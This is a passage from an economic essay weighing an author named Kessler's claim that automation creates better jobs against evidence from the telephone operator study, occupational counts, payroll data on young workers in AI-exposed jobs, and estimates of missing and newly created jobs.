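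Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls close to zero. If the share falls from 60% to 6% but output per worker rises twentyfold, the average wage doubles. Kessler could then be right that automation makes nearly everyone richer, but most income would go to whoever owned the machines. People with no capital would want some claim on that income, and Kessler has rejected both a basic income and a national dividend. His policies make sense if most people can still live well from their work, but they would leave many people exposed if Restrepo is right.

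Kessler would probably reject the premise, since he doubts that AI will become a thinking machine. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also think AGI is distant, so their case against him doesn't depend on it. But they wrote in February 2026, and AI has improved quickly since then.

### Steering AI towards new work

Acemoglu and colleagues want companies to build more AI that makes human skills valuable. They illustrate this with three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. One would guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines would no longer need to pay for expertise. Another would help trained mechanics diagnose rarer faults, though it might also let novices compete with veterans. A third would train mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone can do yet. They call only the third unambiguously "pro-worker", because it creates new tasks without devaluing anyone's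 skills.

They think the market produces too few such tools, partly because a firm can profit from automation that makes the economy less productive. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour at a very profitable firm but would produce only $20 an hour elsewhere. A machine that does the job for $25 an hour saves the firm $5. But the economy has used $25 of resources to free up labour worth $20, so total output is $5 lower. They also blame a tax code that favours software over staff, and an AI industry that treats AGI as its highest goal.

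Their nine proposals include equal tax treatment for hiring people and buying machines, stronger antitrust enforcement, and more rights for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI. They would also use the government's influence in health care and education, where it pays much of the bill. Kessler should like at least one proposal, loosening occupational licensing so that nurses with better tools can do some of the work of doctors, because it would take business away from his "sponges".

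The economist Joshua Gans shares their hope for technology that makes people better off and more equal, but he doubts that anyone can tell from their paper what pro-worker AI is. Some of their examples support his doubt. Schneider Electric's AI assistant halved the time its engineers spent on maintenance reports. The engineers could use that time for harder repairs, or the company could employ fewer engineers. Another of their examples compares an app that coaches cleaners with the one Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ more in purpose than in technology, which would make it hard for an official to subsidise one without the other.

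Kessler's earlier work suggests how he would answer the whole idea, though this is an inference. He judges an invention by how much human effort it saves, so he would consider it wasteful to subsidize tools that need people. He also expects new jobs to appear outside the firm that automates, where a government would have trouble foreseeing them. He would expect companies to lobby for the pro-worker label and then live off it, like the "thieves" on his list.

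Ride-hailing is probably the best example for Kessler's case. Acemoglu and colleagues don't count it as pro-worker because it made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable. Drivers' earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. But ride-hailing gave passengers a better service and opened the trade to newcomers, who now vastly outnumber the old drivers. A policy that steered investment away from it would have protected the old drivers at the expense of this much larger group.

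His objection is weaker against automation of the $25 kind. If the goal is more output from each hour of work, he should oppose a machine that lowers total output, even if it eliminates a job. He could fairly reply that officials could rarely identify such a machine.

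## What has happened to the workers and jobs in question?

Employment statistics can test Kessler's claim that new jobs replace the ones machines eliminate. His claim that the people who lose those jobs end up in better ones is much harder to test, because researchers have to find the same workers again years later. One of the best attempts is a study of American telephone operators.

### The telephone operators

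In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. It was one of the most common jobs for American women. AT&T, then the country's largest employer, was starting to install mechanical exchanges that let customers dial their own calls. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how the change affected the operators and the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

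AT&T usually switched a whole town to dial telephones at once, and it often switched similar towns years apart for reasons that had little to do with local jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't get them until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross took the dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They then used census records to compare 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not.

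The number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city switched. Operators made up only about 2% of young women's employment at any one time, but turnover was high, so the switch may have closed off a first job to as many as 10–15% of some age groups. Yet the young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have jobs as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard, and more went into restaurant work, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell as these women took other jobs, though wage data from the period are limited.

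That result supports Kessler's claim about the economy, but his usual mechanism, lower costs for other firms, can't explain it, because dial telephones did little for productivity. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women who could no longer become operators. This adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

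The women who were already operators did worse. Many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the next census. They compared each operator with similar working women from her neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had kept their switchboards. Ten years later, women whose city had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators and about 4 points less likely to be working at all, or about 7 points if they had been over 25. Among those still working, the typical pay for their occupation had fallen by 5%, while it had risen by 8% for their peers in other cities.

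A 1933 government survey found that 51 of 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less than before.

These losses are moderate, partly because many operators would have stopped working anyway when they married or had children. A 45-year-old accountant today has more to lose, since she probably expects to work for another 20 years. The operators could also move to a city that still had switchboards, and some did. Mechanisation took nearly 60 years to reach the whole country, and the United States still had 350,000 switchboard operators in 1950, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026). A new AI model becomes available in every city on the same day, although firms may take years to reorganise around it.

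### The jobs Kessler named

More than a decade has passed since Kessler used these jobs as examples. The table shows how many people worked in them in 2010, just before his book came out, and in 2023. The counts are rounded, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and include the self-employed.

| Occupation | 2010 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 560,000 | 350,000 | −38% |
| Travel agents | 83,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
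| Lawyers | 730,000 | 860,000 | +18% |
| Doctors | 690,000 | 840,000 | +22% |

The number of payroll jobs in the whole economy grew by about 20% over the same period.

Kessler was right about bank tellers, but the job losses were slow to come. Teller employment held up for decades after ATMs arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. It fell steeply only once customers could bank on their phones. Travel agents lost far more jobs in the decade before the book than they have since, and those who remain seem to have found customers who want more than a booking website.

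Kessler was wrong about lawyers and doctors. The number of lawyers has grown about as fast as jobs in general, and the number of doctors slightly faster, as one might expect in an ageing country. Even the number of paralegals, whom he expected document-scanning software to displace, rose by about 11% between 2023 and 2025, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in September 2026. His prediction that law schools would shrink was more accurate. First-year enrolment fell by nearly 30% between 2010 and 2015 and has only partly recovered, but the main reason for the fall was probably that graduates couldn't find jobs after the recession. Medical schools admit about a fifth more students than they did in 2010.

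The jobs that shrank were the ones without a licence to protect them, which fits the point that a "sponge" is hard to automate. This doesn't prove that licensing was the reason, because demand for medical care would have grown anyway.

These counts don't track where the tellers went. In an article featured in DiMarzio's *Introducing: BGInsights*, Katherine Townsend Kiernan of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, writes that banks are replacing teller jobs with hybrid roles that require digital skills and complex problem-solving. These may well be the better jobs Kessler promised. But Kiernan worries about workers without degrees, who have held many of the old jobs and may not get the new ones.

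### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence on AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. Their sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how easily language models could automate each occupation's tasks.

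They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception, and older workers show no comparable gap. Since 2022, employment in this age group has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

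The 19% gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. It is also a poor measure of unemployment, because someone who can't get an exposed job may take another kind. If exposed and less exposed occupations each start with 100 young workers, and ten who would have worked in the first group work in the second instead, the groups have 90 and 110 workers. That is a gap of 18% with everybody employed. The actual figures are somewhat worse than in this example, since total employment of young workers at these firms fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew.

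### Is AI the cause?

American interest rates rose sharply from 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic had particular reason to stop adding staff. A fall in programmer hiring could therefore have nothing to do with AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Another possible cause is remote work, which may give firms less reason to hire young people, according to research reported in Dobson (2026), *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* The gap also remains after adjusting for remote work.

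The best evidence on AI comes from Anthropic's data on whether people hand a task entirely to its model, Claude, or work through it with Claude. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users hand tasks over. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. The task model would produce this pattern, but interest rates wouldn't obviously do so. The pattern also resembles what Autor and colleagues found for twentieth-century patents.

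There are still good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for the education an occupation requires. This could mean something else has hurt graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it is good at what they learned in college. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

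Evidence from other countries is mixed. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research that found a similar drop in hiring among young British workers in jobs exposed to AI, starting in 2022. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, MoneySense reported in November in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

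The Canadian result shows why the comparison group matters. If hiring falls by a tenth in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, a researcher who looks only at exposed jobs will see damage from AI that disappears when the two groups are compared. In the ADP data, employment of young people in less exposed jobs grew, so the same comparison shows a large gap. Both findings could be right, because firms in the two countries may have adopted AI at different speeds and Canada may have had a weaker job market for other reasons.

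The choice of exposure measure also matters. A rating of what AI could do counts a job as exposed even if nobody in it uses AI, while a measure of use misses employers who stopped hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a third approach, in which the Budget Lab at Yale measured how the mix of occupations across the whole labour market had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab found that the mix was broadly stable, which is useful evidence against mass displacement up to the summer of 2025. But a change confined to people in their early twenties would barely affect this measure.

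### Missing jobs and new ones

In November 2026 a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which President Biden's commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped set up, estimated that the United States was short of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the number of such jobs at about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued along its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

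The 1.5 million figure is less solid than the 700,000, because it depends on the assumption that growth would otherwise have continued at the same pace. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. They also give some evidence that points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while that share had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

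Two months earlier, The Economist was much more cheerful, estimating that AI had created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI since mid-2023. Employment in five industries involved in building data centres, such as electrical contracting, had grown by about 320,000 more than broader trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. Employment of engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists had grown by about 730,000 more than if it had only kept pace with professional employment overall. These gains total just over a million jobs, though The Economist accepts that AI did not create all of them.

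Other estimates are similar. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, used career histories to look for jobs that would not exist without AI and found about a million. LinkedIn counted roughly 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025, and nearly half a million jobs in data centres.

The estimate of a million jobs created is believable, but comparing it with 200,000 layoffs makes AI look better than it should. If firms cut back mainly by not hiring, most of the losses won't show up as layoffs. The Economist says the new jobs appear more than enough to offset weaker hiring in back-office roles too, but this is harder to establish. Its estimate that 730,000 jobs were created is also biased, because it measures AI-related professions against professional employment overall. If AI reduced hiring in other professions, that benchmark would fall and the estimate would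 rise.

It would be equally wrong to subtract the million from Burning Glass's 1.5 million to get a net loss of 500,000. The white-collar shortfall is already a net figure, because the 31.9 million people with jobs include any new AI engineers. Electricians at data centres are not counted in that figure, so their jobs do partly offset the shortfall.

These electricians give Kessler's case some support. He wrote that when the vacuum cleaner put sweepers out of work, its manufacturers were hiring. The same is true of AI. The Economist reports that hourly earnings rose by more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing in the year to June 2026 and by nearly 8% among electrical contractors. But many of these jobs depend on companies continuing to build data centres at the current rate. Kessler's more important prediction is that cheaper services will let other firms expand and hire. The growth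 in the number of paralegals and a 6% rise in market-research analysts may be early signs of this, but The Economist doesn't estimate how many jobs cheaper services have created in total.

These jobs often go to different people from those who lost theirs. Since January 2023, employment has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative work to lose another 752,000 jobs by 2035. A secretary could retrain as an electrician, but it would take her years, and the national total would be the same if a school-leaver took the job instead.

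### Productivity and unemployment

If Kessler is right, output per hour should rise and unemployment should stay low. Unemployment was 4.1% in August 2026, lower than in almost 90% of months over the past 50 years. Employers added 162,000 jobs that month, compared with the 36,000 that he called "lousy" in 2011. The gap between the unemployment rate for 20- to 24-year-olds and the overall rate was also close to its lowest in decades. AI has clearly not caused mass unemployment so far.

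This doesn't contradict the payroll evidence on young workers. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have gone back to college or stopped looking for work, and it counts a graduate working in a coffee shop as employed. Announced AI-related job cuts, at about 16,000 a month in 2026, are also tiny compared with the 1.7 million workers American employers let go in a typical month.

Productivity growth gives Kessler less support. *Frozen job ladder*, an analysis by the Canadian bank RBC, put it at an annual rate of only 0.8% in the most recent quarter. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so one weak quarter doesn't prove much. But RBC's economists would expect a real shift towards AI to look more like the spread of computers and the internet, which produced growth above 3% a year.

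The sectors that do most of the country's office work provide a stronger case. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports Levanon's finding that employment in these sectors had fallen 1.9% since November 2022, while their output kept growing and private employment elsewhere rose 4.1%. Levanon thinks these sectors have driven a surge in productivity across the economy. They are producing more with fewer workers, as Kessler recommends, but the figures can't show how much of the gain comes from AI.

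These sectors account for more than 40% of American output but only 20% of employment, so output per worker is at least 2.7 times as high as in the rest of the economy. Some of that difference comes from capital rather than the workers. Still, if people who would once have had office jobs now work in less productive sectors, they will hold down the national average even as offices become more efficient. They would be in the same position as the 20 displaced workers in the earlier example.
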